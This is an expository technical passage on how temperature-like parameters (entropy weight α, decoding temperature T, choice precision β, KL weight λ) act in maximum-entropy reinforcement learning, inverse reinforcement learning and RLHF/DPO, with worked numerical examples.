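Choosing α by hand for each task is time-consuming, as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) notes. A good value also changes during training, because the rewards that the policy collects grow as it improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore restate the problem. They maximise reward alone, on the condition that the policy's average entropy is at least a target H̄. The Lagrange multiplier for this condition is α, which the program adjusts by taking small steps to reduce

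$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] - \bar{H}\right)$$

The entropy weight α rises when the policy's entropy is below the target, making randomness more valuable, and falls when entropy is above it. Doubling all the rewards would double α and leave the policy unchanged, so the choice of reward units no longer matters. The target applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

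The usual entropy target is −1 nat for each dimension of the action, such as each motor. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. For example, an action drawn uniformly from an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. A target of −1 nat corresponds to a width of about 0.37.

With automatic tuning, soft actor-critic performed well on all the simulated tasks that Haarnoja and colleagues tried. They also trained a small four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in about two hours of real time. The robot then handled slopes, wooden blocks and steps that were not part of its training.

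Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, identify two weaknesses in this scheme. The estimates of Q include α times future entropy, so they become out of date whenever α changes. The tuning rule also uses only the entropy of single steps and does not account for how randomness adds up over time. They propose learning separate values for future reward and future entropy, neither of which contains α. The program combines these values when it updates the policy, and tunes α so that the discounted entropy of the whole trajectory matches a budget.

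Over five runs, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm scored 12,542 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 10,829 for the version that tunes single-step entropy. On a four-legged "ant", the scores were 8,640 and 7,086. The humanoid result is harder to interpret because they set its entropy target to an average of −20 nats per action dimension, 20 times further below zero than usual. A policy with that entropy is almost deterministic, so some of the gain may have come from using less randomness rather than from allocating it better. The ant result is better evidence for the method because it used the normal target.

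### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same objective by treating control as a problem of inference. Attach to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable O_t, which stands for "this step was optimal", and assume that

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \exp(r_t/\alpha)$$

Now suppose someone reports that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ, meaning the whole sequence of situations and actions, becomes

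$$P(\tau \mid O) \propto P(s_1) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp\left(\sum_t r_t/\alpha\right)$$

The agent looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to this distribution in KL divergence. Cetin and Celiktutan (2022), in *Policy Gradient With Serial Markov Chain Reasoning*, give a compact version of the next step. The environment's own probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, leaving

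$$\alpha\, D_{KL}\left(P_\pi(\tau)\,\|\,P(\tau \mid O)\right) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising reward plus α times entropy. As before, we can absorb α into the units of reward, but it still affects the objective, because the size of the rewards then determines how much reward the agent will give up for randomness.

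If each action has only one possible result, the best policy produces every complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α), as in the path-level model of human choice. If the reward for each token is its log-probability under a language model and α = T, the best policy without discounting performs whole-sequence tempering. Ordinary token-by-token decoding at temperature T, by contrast, applies the softmax only to the immediate reward and omits the soft value of what follows.

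### Why chance needs a correction

The inference above goes wrong in an environment with chance events unless it holds the environment's probabilities fixed. Learning that every step was optimal is evidence about the agent's luck as well as its actions. Without a correction, the action value becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha \ln \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp(V(s')/\alpha)\right]$$

Suppose a gamble leads to a value of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. Its average value is −4, but at α = 1 this formula gives ln(0.1e⁵ + 0.9e⁻⁵), or 2.7, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a safe option worth 0. Lowering α makes the mistake worse, because the formula's value approaches 5, the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

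Levine explains the error as an agent behaving as if it had some control over chance. His correction fixes the environment's probabilities so that inference can change only the policy. The action value then uses the ordinary average of V(s′), as in the soft Bellman equation.

### Robustness, exploration and smoother learning

One argument for the entropy bonus is that it protects an agent against changes in its environment. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove versions of this claim for changes in the rewards and in the results of actions.

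A choice between two actions shows how the reward version works when α = 1. Let d_a be the amount that an adversary adds to the reward of action a, after seeing the policy, and suppose the adversary must satisfy

$$e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2} \le 2$$

Leaving both rewards unchanged satisfies the condition, as does cutting one and raising the other by enough. The most damaging change is d_a = −ln(2π_a), which cuts the reward most for the action the agent uses most. An agent that always picks the same action loses 0.69, one that picks it 90% of the time loses 0.37, and one that splits evenly loses nothing. In general, the loss is ln 2 minus the entropy of the policy, so maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising worst-case reward.

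The result for changed dynamics has more conditions. To do well at a task with positive reward r over T steps, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{T} \ln r(s,a) + H(s' \mid s,a)$$

The last term measures how unpredictable the environment is after each action, and a designer can ignore it only if it is the same everywhere. Training on this reward then maximises a lower bound on performance in the worst environment within a set that grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger α protects against larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine caution that this set differs from the sets of disturbances engineers usually study, and that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

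In one experiment, a simulated robot had to put a peg into a hole. When an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded. Both kinds of policy succeeded with smaller shifts and failed with larger ones. In another task, someone shifted the object while the robot was pushing it, and only the policy with the largest α withstood big shifts.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a result in the other direction. For any set of possible reward functions, there is some reward for which the maximum-entropy policy has the best worst-case performance over that set. But that reward is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, so a designer would have to solve the worst-case problem before writing down the reward.

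A second argument is that entropy helps learning by encouraging exploration. Haarnoja and colleagues observe that the program still gives up on clearly bad options. Researchers also argue that entropy smooths the optimisation problem, so that small changes to the policy are less likely to leave it stuck. These claims are about training and depend on the task, and they don't imply that the finished agent should act randomly.

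### α does not measure what the agent doesn't know

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the softmax probabilities do not, in general, express an agent's uncertainty about which action is best, although the language of inference can suggest that they do.

Suppose there are 100 actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to 100 each give 0.9. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. If many rounds remain, the agent should try action 2 immediately. At worst, it gets 3 less than action 1 would have given in that round, and it then knows which action is best for all the remaining rounds.

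No value of α gives the right behaviour, because a softmax agent uses only the average reward of action 2, which is 0, and ignores the fact that the actual reward is unknown. At α = 1 the agent picks action 2 about once in 245 rounds. Lowering α makes this rarer, and raising α can't make it more frequent than once in 100 rounds, which is the rate when the agent chooses completely at random.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does represent what the agent doesn't know. In each round the agent draws one of the possible worlds according to its current beliefs and takes the best action in that world. In this example, it tries action 2 in the first round with probability one half, and O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate an average total loss of 2. They also show how to modify the inference approach so that it explores well. They accept that the unmodified approach has produced good algorithms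 for problems where exploration is not the main difficulty.

An engineer can still tie α to uncertainty by adding a rule for it. Hu, Abbeel and Fox (2021), in *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, lower α in each situation as the program collects more data about it. The information about uncertainty comes from the count of past data and affects the policy through α. They cite a result that, for two actions whose estimated value gap has mean μ and variance σ², the α that removes bias from the updates is σ²/(2μ). With a mean gap of 1 and a variance of 1, α is 0.5, and once four times as much data cuts the variance to 0.25, α is 0.125. Their method beat the versions with a fixed α in four of six Atari games, although scores varied widely and there were only three runs per game.

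### When entropy leads to the wrong action

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes tasks where success requires precise actions at critical moments. In the simplest example, an action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good situation, and any other first action leads to a bad one. In the good situation, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gets a reward of 1, and any other action gets −20. In the bad situation, every action gets −1.

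| | Reward when acting well | Entropy (nats) | Soft value at α = 1 | After discounting by 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good situation | 1 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 | −0.603 |
| Bad situation | −1 | ln 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.304 |

The bad situation has the higher soft value because the agent's actions there don't matter, so it can act completely at random. Soft actor-critic learned to go there almost every time. The exact softmax policy would still choose the good situation 43% of the time, so part of the failure came from the algorithm's policy, a single-peaked bell curve that has to put most of its probability on one side. With α below about 0.87, the good situation would have the higher soft value.

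Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any α, such a trap can be built into any problem with continuous actions by adding situations to it. The added situations leave the highest-reward policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. This doesn't contradict the proof that a lower α never reduces reward, because each trap is built for a particular α.

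They also compared soft actor-critic, with α fixed at 0.2, against proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, run without an entropy bonus. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better on three other tasks. In one of these, the agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. PPO got stuck in front of it because moving straight towards the goal brought an immediate reward.

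The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison can't show on its own that entropy caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a second estimate of Q without the entropy term and using it whenever the two estimates differed greatly. This mostly corrected the behaviour of soft actor-critic on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Tuning α automatically helped with some of the difficult tasks but never beat PPO. A single α applies in every situation, so it can't remove the entropy bonus only at critical moments.

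### Solving again and changing the sampler

The proof about α and reward compares policies that are each the best for their own α, so it doesn't apply to solving the problem once and then making the policy less random. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem where the difference between these two approaches is large.

An agent starts at the first of ten positions in a row. At each position it can stop or move on. Stopping gives a reward of 0.9 at the first position, 0.8 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Moving on from the tenth gives 0.5. The agent gets the highest reward by stopping at once. At α = 1, however, moving on from the first position has a soft value of 2.74, compared with 0.9 for stopping, because ten endings are still possible after moving on.

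The table follows from the soft Bellman equation without discounting. In the last column, the soft values for each α are the same, but the agent always takes the action with the higher soft value instead of choosing randomly.

| α | Chance of stopping at once | Expected reward | Total entropy (nats) | Reward after removing the randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.53 | 2.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 0.74 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
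| 0.1 | 62% | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.90 |

Re-solving the problem at a lower α raises the reward every time, as the proof implies, but removing the randomness from the policy for α = 0.2 lowers the reward from 0.74 to 0.50. Without randomness, the agent moves on at every position to keep other options available, but never takes them. The first action with the higher soft value is the right one only when α is below about 0.14.

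The bound on lost reward and the result that a larger α gives more robustness also both assume a policy solved at the α in question. They don't apply to sharpening or flattening a finished policy, except when there is a single decision with nothing after it. In that case the action values don't depend on α, so adjusting the finished policy is the same as solving again at a new α. Lowering T on a trained language model changes only the sampler, so the proof gives no reason to expect better answers.

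Engineers change how they sample actions from trained control policies. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic using the policy's average action instead of a random draw, with good results on their tasks. These results are experimental, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them on other tasks.

Adding randomness to a policy after training does not have the same effect as training it with an entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to cross a map with penalized areas near the start, then added a new obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy moved precisely near the penalized areas and more randomly later, and it often got around the obstacle. An ordinary policy with random noise added to its actions could also get around it, but only by straying into the penalized areas.

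Painter and colleagues avoid the problem in the row of ten positions by scoring actions on reward alone. Their program picks actions with a softmax while it searches for a plan, so the temperature affects only how it searches. With enough search, the program recommends the highest-reward action at any temperature.

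## One small decision worked through with all three temperatures

Someone choosing lunch can go to a café that serves one good dish or a canteen that serves ten dull ones. Choosing the café (option A) ends the decision with a reward of 1. Choosing the canteen (option B) leads to a second choice among the ten dishes, each with a reward of 0. There are eleven possible outcomes and no chance events. Only A gives a reward, and that reward is 1, so the average reward equals the probability of choosing A.

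### Solving for the best policy

Start with an agent that maximises reward plus α times entropy. If it reaches the second choice, all ten endings are equally good, so it picks among them at random. That earns an entropy of ln 10 and gives B an action value of α ln 10, by the soft Bellman equation. A has an action value of 1. The softmax of these two values is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + 10}$$

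At α = 1 this is 2.72/12.72, or 0.214. The agent takes B, the option with no reward, almost four times in five because B has an action value of 2.30. Always taking A would score 1 on this objective, compared with 2.30 for always taking B. The best policy scores 2.54, with 0.21 from reward and 2.33 from entropy.

More training would not help, since 0.214 is the exact optimum. Zhang and colleagues likewise stress that the bias towards the worse situation in their traps remains after learning has converged.

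At α = 0.5 the agent takes A with probability 7.39/17.39, or 0.425. A becomes the more likely choice once α falls below 0.434, where α ln 10 equals 1, and its probability approaches 1 as α goes to 0. As α grows very large, all eleven outcomes approach equal probability, so A's probability falls towards 1/11, or about 9%.

The agent's preference for B depends on everything that can happen after B, not just the length of the next menu. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents whose only goal is to keep many future actions and situations open. They favour an action that leads to a longer menu, but almost never take it if every option on that menu leads to a dead end. In the lunch example, every option ends within two steps, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding dead ends.

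### Making the finished policy less random

We can treat the policy for α = 1 as a small language model. Its first token is A with probability 0.214 or B with probability 0.786, and after B it writes one of ten further tokens, each with probability 0.1. A user who wants more reward might lower the decoding temperature to 0.5.

Sampling each token at T = 0.5 squares the two first-step probabilities, giving 0.046 and 0.618. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.069. The second-step probabilities don't change, because ten equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. As T approaches 0, so does the probability of A.

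Halving T and halving α have opposite effects on the log-odds of A against B. At α = 1, the log-odds are 1 − 2.30 = −1.30, where 1 is A's reward and 2.30 is the entropy credit for B's ten endings. Solving again at α = 0.5 doubles only the reward term, so the log-odds rise to 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. Halving T doubles both terms and gives −2.61, because the sampling program rescales the finished probabilities, in which reward and entropy are already combined.

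Whole-sequence tempering at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities of the eleven complete outputs instead. A's probability becomes 0.0457. Each of the ten endings after B goes from 0.0786 to 0.0062, for a total of 0.0618. After rescaling, A has 0.425, the same as in the control problem at α = 0.5. The two match because the policy for α = 1 gives each output a probability proportional to exp(reward), and squaring that gives exp(2 × reward), which is the solution for α = 0.5. In a problem like this one, tempering whole outputs at T turns the solution for α into the solution for αT.

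Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a formula for the difference between the two kinds of tempering. For any two next tokens a and b,

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ to } b \text{, whole outputs}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ to } b \text{, each token}} = \exp\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{T} - 1\right)(H_b - H_a)\right)$$

where H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T of the text that follows each token. Like ordinary entropy, it measures spread. At T = 0.5 it is minus the log of the probability that two independent continuations turn out identical. Nothing follows A, so its value there is 0. Two continuations of B match one time in ten, which gives ln 10. Tempering whole outputs therefore makes the odds of A ten times as high as tempering each token does, 0.74 against 0.074. At T = 0.25 the factor is 1,000.

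The factor depends on both the number of endings and how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. If one of the ten endings had a probability of 0.91 after B and the other nine had 0.01 each, two continuations would match 83% of the time, and the factor at T = 0.5 would be only 1.2.

### Two models of the person choosing lunch

The person has a choice precision of β = 1. In the action-level model, she compares the café with the best reward the canteen can lead to, which is 0. She picks the café 73.1% of the time, however many dull dishes the canteen has. In the path-level model, she chooses among eleven complete lunches and picks the café 21.4% of the time.

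Because each action here has a single possible result, the path-level formula is the control formula with 1/β in place of α. The probabilities of A at three temperatures are:

| What changes | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, with the control problem solved again | 0.214 | 0.425 | 1 |
| T, applied to each step of the policy for α = 1 | 0.214 | 0.069 | 0 |
| T, applied to whole outputs of that policy | 0.214 | 0.425 | 1 |
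| 1/β in the action-level model | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 1/β in the path-level model | 0.214 | 0.425 | 1 |

The path-level model gives an implausible result in the canteen example, for much the same reason as in the red and blue bus example. But the action-level model has odd consequences too. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes share their first stretch of road. The action-level model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and the split is different on the return journey. The path-level model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

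Ziebart and colleagues also compared the models on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitting them to a fifth of the usable trips and testing them on the other 7,403. On the test trips, the path-level model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action-level model. The path-level model also gave the typical real route about 2.9 times as much probability. Both results favour the path-level model for driving, though the first margin is small. To save computing time, the researchers fitted the path-level model to a limited set of reasonably good routes, so the test doesn't show that a driver's choices depend on every possible detour.

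### An observer who assumes the wrong model

Suppose an observer knows that β = 1 and wants to infer how much better the café's dish is than a canteen dish. Under the action-level model, the reward gap is the log-odds of choosing the café. Under the path-level model, the observer adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to those log-odds to correct for the canteen's ten dishes.

| How the person really chooses | True gap in favour of the café | Share of café lunches | Gap inferred with the action-level model | Gap inferred with the path-level model |
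|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-level | 1 | 21.4% | −1.30 | 1 |
| Action-level | 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 3.30 |
| Action-level | −1 | 26.9% | −1 | 1.30 |

In the first row, an observer who assumes the action-level model concludes that the person prefers canteen food, and an assistant acting on this would send her to the canteen every day. In the second row, an observer who assumes the path-level model correctly infers which option the person prefers, but estimates the gap at more than three times its true size. In the third row, the person slightly prefers the canteen, and the same observer infers the opposite.

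Seeing more lunches would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Changing β wouldn't help either, because dividing −1.30 by any positive number leaves it negative.

This mistake is more serious than using the wrong temperature in the right model, which, with unlimited data, only rescales the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate's wider guarantee for the action-level model doesn't cover this mistake, because the path-level diner's most frequent choice, eating in the canteen (78.6% of the time), isn't the best one.

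An observer could tell which model applies by watching how the diner's choices change with the menu. If the canteen cut its ten dishes to two, the path-level diner would go to the café 57.6% of the time instead of 21.4%, and with a single canteen dish she would go 73.1% of the time. The action-level diner would go to the café 73.1% of the time with any of these menus. An observer couldn't tell the models apart from one fixed menu, because either model can match any share of café lunches if the reward gap is chosen to fit.

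### A sure reward against a gamble

So far each action has had one possible result. In a second case, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of +4 and −4.

The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the maximum-entropy agent chooses between values of 1 and 0. At α = 1, it takes the sure reward with probability 0.731. The sizes of the possible win and loss don't affect this probability as long as the gamble's average stays 0.

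Weighting complete paths by exp(reward) gives a very different answer. There are now three paths, and the weight of each is the probability of its chance event times the exponential of its reward:

| Path | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | e¹ = 2.72 | 0.091 |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.30 | 0.909 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 × e⁻⁴ = 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The gamble gets a probability of 0.91, almost all of it from the winning path. But no policy could produce that path that often, because even an agent that always gambles wins only half the time.

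*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the error as if the agent could choose the outcome it wants at a "log cost". Here the log cost of a certain win would be ln 2, or 0.69, which would leave 3.31 of the reward of 4, far more than the sure reward of 1.

A lower temperature widens the gap between the two methods. At 0.5, the maximum-entropy agent takes the sure reward with probability 0.881, while an agent using path weighting takes the gamble with probability 0.995. Path weighting makes the sure reward more likely than the gamble only at temperatures above about 7.7, where both options are close to 50%. Levine's correction, which holds the environment's probabilities fixed, returns the probability of the sure reward at temperature 1 to 0.731.

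Ziebart and colleagues used this weighting for environments with chance events, but offered it as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their road network had no randomness. The approximation fails badly in the gamble. An observer who saw someone take the sure reward 73.1% of the time and used path weighting with β = 1 would wrongly infer that the reward was worth 4.31 to that person instead of 1.

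Chance also reverses the earlier result about tempering. If we start with the policy for α = 1 and lower T to 0.5, tempering the agent's one choice gives the sure reward a probability of 0.881, the same as solving again at α = 0.5. Tempering whole paths gives 0.937 because it squares the probabilities of winning and losing separately. This wrongly penalizes the gamble for having two outcomes, since the agent doesn't choose between them.

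A language model that writes every token itself doesn't have this problem, because adding a token to the text has only one result. The problem arises if the text also includes replies from a user or results from a search engine.

### When the temperatures coincide

Suppose the canteen has a single dish, so lunch is one choice between rewards of 1 and 0. If a language model's logits equal those rewards, T, 1/β and α all have the same effect. The probability of A, the option with reward 1, is 0.731 when they are 1 and 0.881 when they are 0.5.

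That agreement requires three conditions. Over several steps, the path-level model, the control problem and tempering can still agree, but three other conditions replace the first. T must then be applied to a policy already solved at α = 1.

| Applies to | Condition | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | Nothing follows the choice | With ten endings after B, the action-level model gives A 0.731 and the control problem gives 0.214 |
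| Both | The scores are rewards in common units | A language model's logits reflect how often its training text mentions A and B |
| Both | There is no reference distribution | A penalty for moving away from a policy that usually takes B |
| Several steps | Each action has one possible result | The sure reward gets 0.731 in the control problem and 0.09 with path weighting |
| Several steps | Tempering applies to whole sequences | Tempering each step at T = 0.5 gives A 0.069 instead of 0.425 |
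| Several steps | Later steps count as much as earlier ones | With a discount factor of 0.9, A gets 0.255 instead of 0.214 |

The condition on scores is the one that ordinary language models do not meet. Suppose a model's training text mentions the canteen four times as often as the café. The model then gives the café (A) a probability of 0.2, however good the food is. Halving T to 0.5 reduces this to 0.059, whereas halving α or 1/β in the one-step choice raises A's probability from 0.731 to 0.881.

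A reference distribution can change the choice probabilities even in a single decision. Suppose the designer replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, and the reference policy takes B 90% of the time. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/λ) and normalizes, so it takes A with probability 0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9), or about 0.232. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, that probability would be about 0.731.

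Over several steps, a reference distribution can matter even if it is uniform. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) treats a uniform reference as equivalent to the usual entropy bonus, apart from a constant. This holds when every situation offers the same number of actions, but the lunch decision offers two at first and ten later. With a uniform reference, the soft value averages over the ten endings instead of adding them up, so B's value falls from 2.30 to 0 and the probability of choosing A returns to 0.731.

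This matches the action-level model only because the ten dishes all have the same value. If one dish were worth 2 and the other nine 0, the uniform reference would give A a probability of 0.624, the action-level model 0.269 and the path-level model 0.142.

The same numerical value can also have different effects as λ and as α, even for the same model. If the reward is an output's own log-probability and the reference is the original model, Tomihari and Sato show that the best policy raises each output's probability to the power 1 + 1/λ, up to renormalization. For the small language model built from the lunch decision, λ = 1 squares the probabilities, which raises A's probability to 0.425 after renormalization and is equivalent to T = 0.5. With the same reward, an entropy weight of α = 1 would leave A's probability at 0.214, equivalent to T = 1.

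With discounting, the two models no longer agree, because the entropy from B's ten endings arrives one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1, that entropy is worth 2.07 instead of 2.30, which raises the probability of A to 0.255. The path-level model still gives 0.214, since discounting doesn't change a reward of 0 or a reward that arrives immediately.

The condition on tempering is stricter than it needs to be. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) shows that tempering one token gives the same probabilities as tempering whole outputs if a quantity that depends on the possible continuations is the same for every next token. This always holds for the last token of an output because nothing follows it, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes. It would also hold for the first step of the lunch decision if the café, too, had ten dishes, each with a reward of 1. Then B would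 have no advantage in variety, and every row of the temperature table would give A a probability of 0.731 at temperature 1 and 0.881 at 0.5.

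## Three temperatures in one pipeline: training a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on human preferences. It starts from a reference model already trained to write passable answers. This model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to these picks with the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that the annotators' choices have some precision β. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from the reference model. Users sample from the trained model at a decoding temperature T.

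Using more precise annotators has the same effect on the ideal trained model as lowering λ, because that model depends only on the ratio of β to λ. Lowering T has a different effect and can make the better answer less common.

### The policy that training aims for

Write r(y) for the reward model's score for answer y, and π_ref for the reference model. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

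$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof of which policy is best. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}\right] = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

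where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}$$

Z does not depend on π, and the last divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*. For any two answers a and b, it gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\lambda}$$

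The trained log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by λ.

Something similar holds for each token. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that under this kind of training the difference between the trained and reference logits is proportional to the action value, the Q of control problems. A trained logit is thus the sum of a part that reflects how common the token was in the reference model's text and a part that reflects how much reward tends to follow it.

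At λ = 0.1, a common setting, a reward gap of 2 adds 20 to the log-odds. The reference model's log-odds can be just as large for long answers. If its log-probabilities for two 100-token answers differ by an average of 0.2 nats per token, they differ by 20 nats in total. In practice, training moves towards π* in small steps and may stop well before reaching it.

### Annotators' noise sets the unit of λ

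RLHF usually fixes the annotators' precision at 1, so the fitted reward gap between two answers is the log-odds of the annotators' choice. Suppose that the better answer is worth Δ more than the other in some fixed unit of value. Annotators with precision β produce a fitted gap of βΔ, so training adds βΔ/λ to the log-odds. Less reliable annotators shrink the rewards and leave the model closer to the reference. If the reference model gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.2, the trained model gives it these probabilities:

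| Annotators pick the better answer | Fitted reward gap | λ = 2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of the time | 2 | 0.405 | 0.649 |
| 73% of the time | 1 | 0.292 | 0.405 |

Halving the annotators' precision has the same effect as doubling the KL weight λ, so a λ that worked with careful annotators is a heavier penalty when the annotators are in a hurry. Pitis points out that engineers waste effort when they search over both the reward scale and λ, since searching over their ratio covers every case.

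A single λ can offset a fall in precision only if the fall is the same for all questions. Suppose annotators agree 98% of the time on which of two answers has better spelling, but only 60% of the time on which gives the right dose of a drug. If the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 0.2 in both cases, training at λ = 1 raises it to 0.925 for spelling and 0.273 for the dose. The model improves most where annotators are most consistent, even if the dose matters more.

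If every annotator prefers the same answer, or a pair has only one label, no finite reward gap fits that pair best on its own, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. In practice, the reward model scores many similar pairs with the same network, and engineers often stop fitting it early, as Xiao and colleagues did. The size of the rewards then depends partly on when the fitting stopped. Xiao and colleagues suggest that λ can help correct for a reward model whose scale is wrong.

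### The β in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \lambda \ln Z$$

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. Suppose an annotator preferred answer y_w to answer y_l. The loss for that comparison is

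$$-\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, the KL weight. In this loss, β multiplies a difference between two scores, as the choice precision does in the Bradley–Terry formula, so readers can easily mistake it for the annotators' precision, which is still fixed at 1.

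The two-answer example confirms this, giving the same probabilities as the table. If 88% of annotators prefer the better answer, the loss is lowest when the quantity in brackets is 2. At λ = 2, the log-odds must rise by 1 from the reference model's −1.39, which gives the better answer a probability of 0.405. At λ = 1, they must rise by 2, which gives a probability of 0.649.

An engineer who confused the two βs, and raised the wrong one because the annotators were unusually reliable, would get a model that stayed closer to the reference model and learned less from the annotators' preferences.

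The loss also makes each comparison's pull on the model proportional to the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.12 when the implied gap is 2 in the right direction and 0.88 when it is 2 in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

### Halving λ and halving T

Suppose the engineers have trained the model at λ = 2, with a reward gap of 2, and want the better answer more often. They can retrain at λ = 1 or sample the existing model at T = 0.5. The table separates the log-odds of the better answer into the part from the reference model and the part from the reward. (We can treat each answer as a single choice, which avoids the difference between tempering tokens and tempering whole outputs.)

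| | From the reference | From the reward | Total log-odds | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 2, sampled at T = 1 | −1.39 | 1.00 | −0.39 | 0.405 |
| Retrained at λ = 1, sampled at T = 1 | −1.39 | 2.00 | 0.61 | 0.649 |
| Trained at λ = 2, sampled at T = 0.5 | −2.77 | 2.00 | −0.77 | 0.316 |

Halving λ doubles only the part of the log-odds that comes from the reward, while halving T doubles both parts, as it did in the lunch decision. The reference model's odds were 4 to 1 in favor of the worse answer, and T = 0.5 turns them into 16 to 1.

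In general, sampling a trained model at T gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\lambda T}\right)$$

up to normalisation. This is the policy that training would aim for with a KL weight of λT and a reference model that was itself at temperature T.

Lowering T helps when training has made the better answer more likely than the other, which in this example requires λ below 2/ln 4, or about 1.44. At λ = 1, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the better answer from 0.649 to 0.773. Lowering λ to 0.5 instead would raise it to 0.932.

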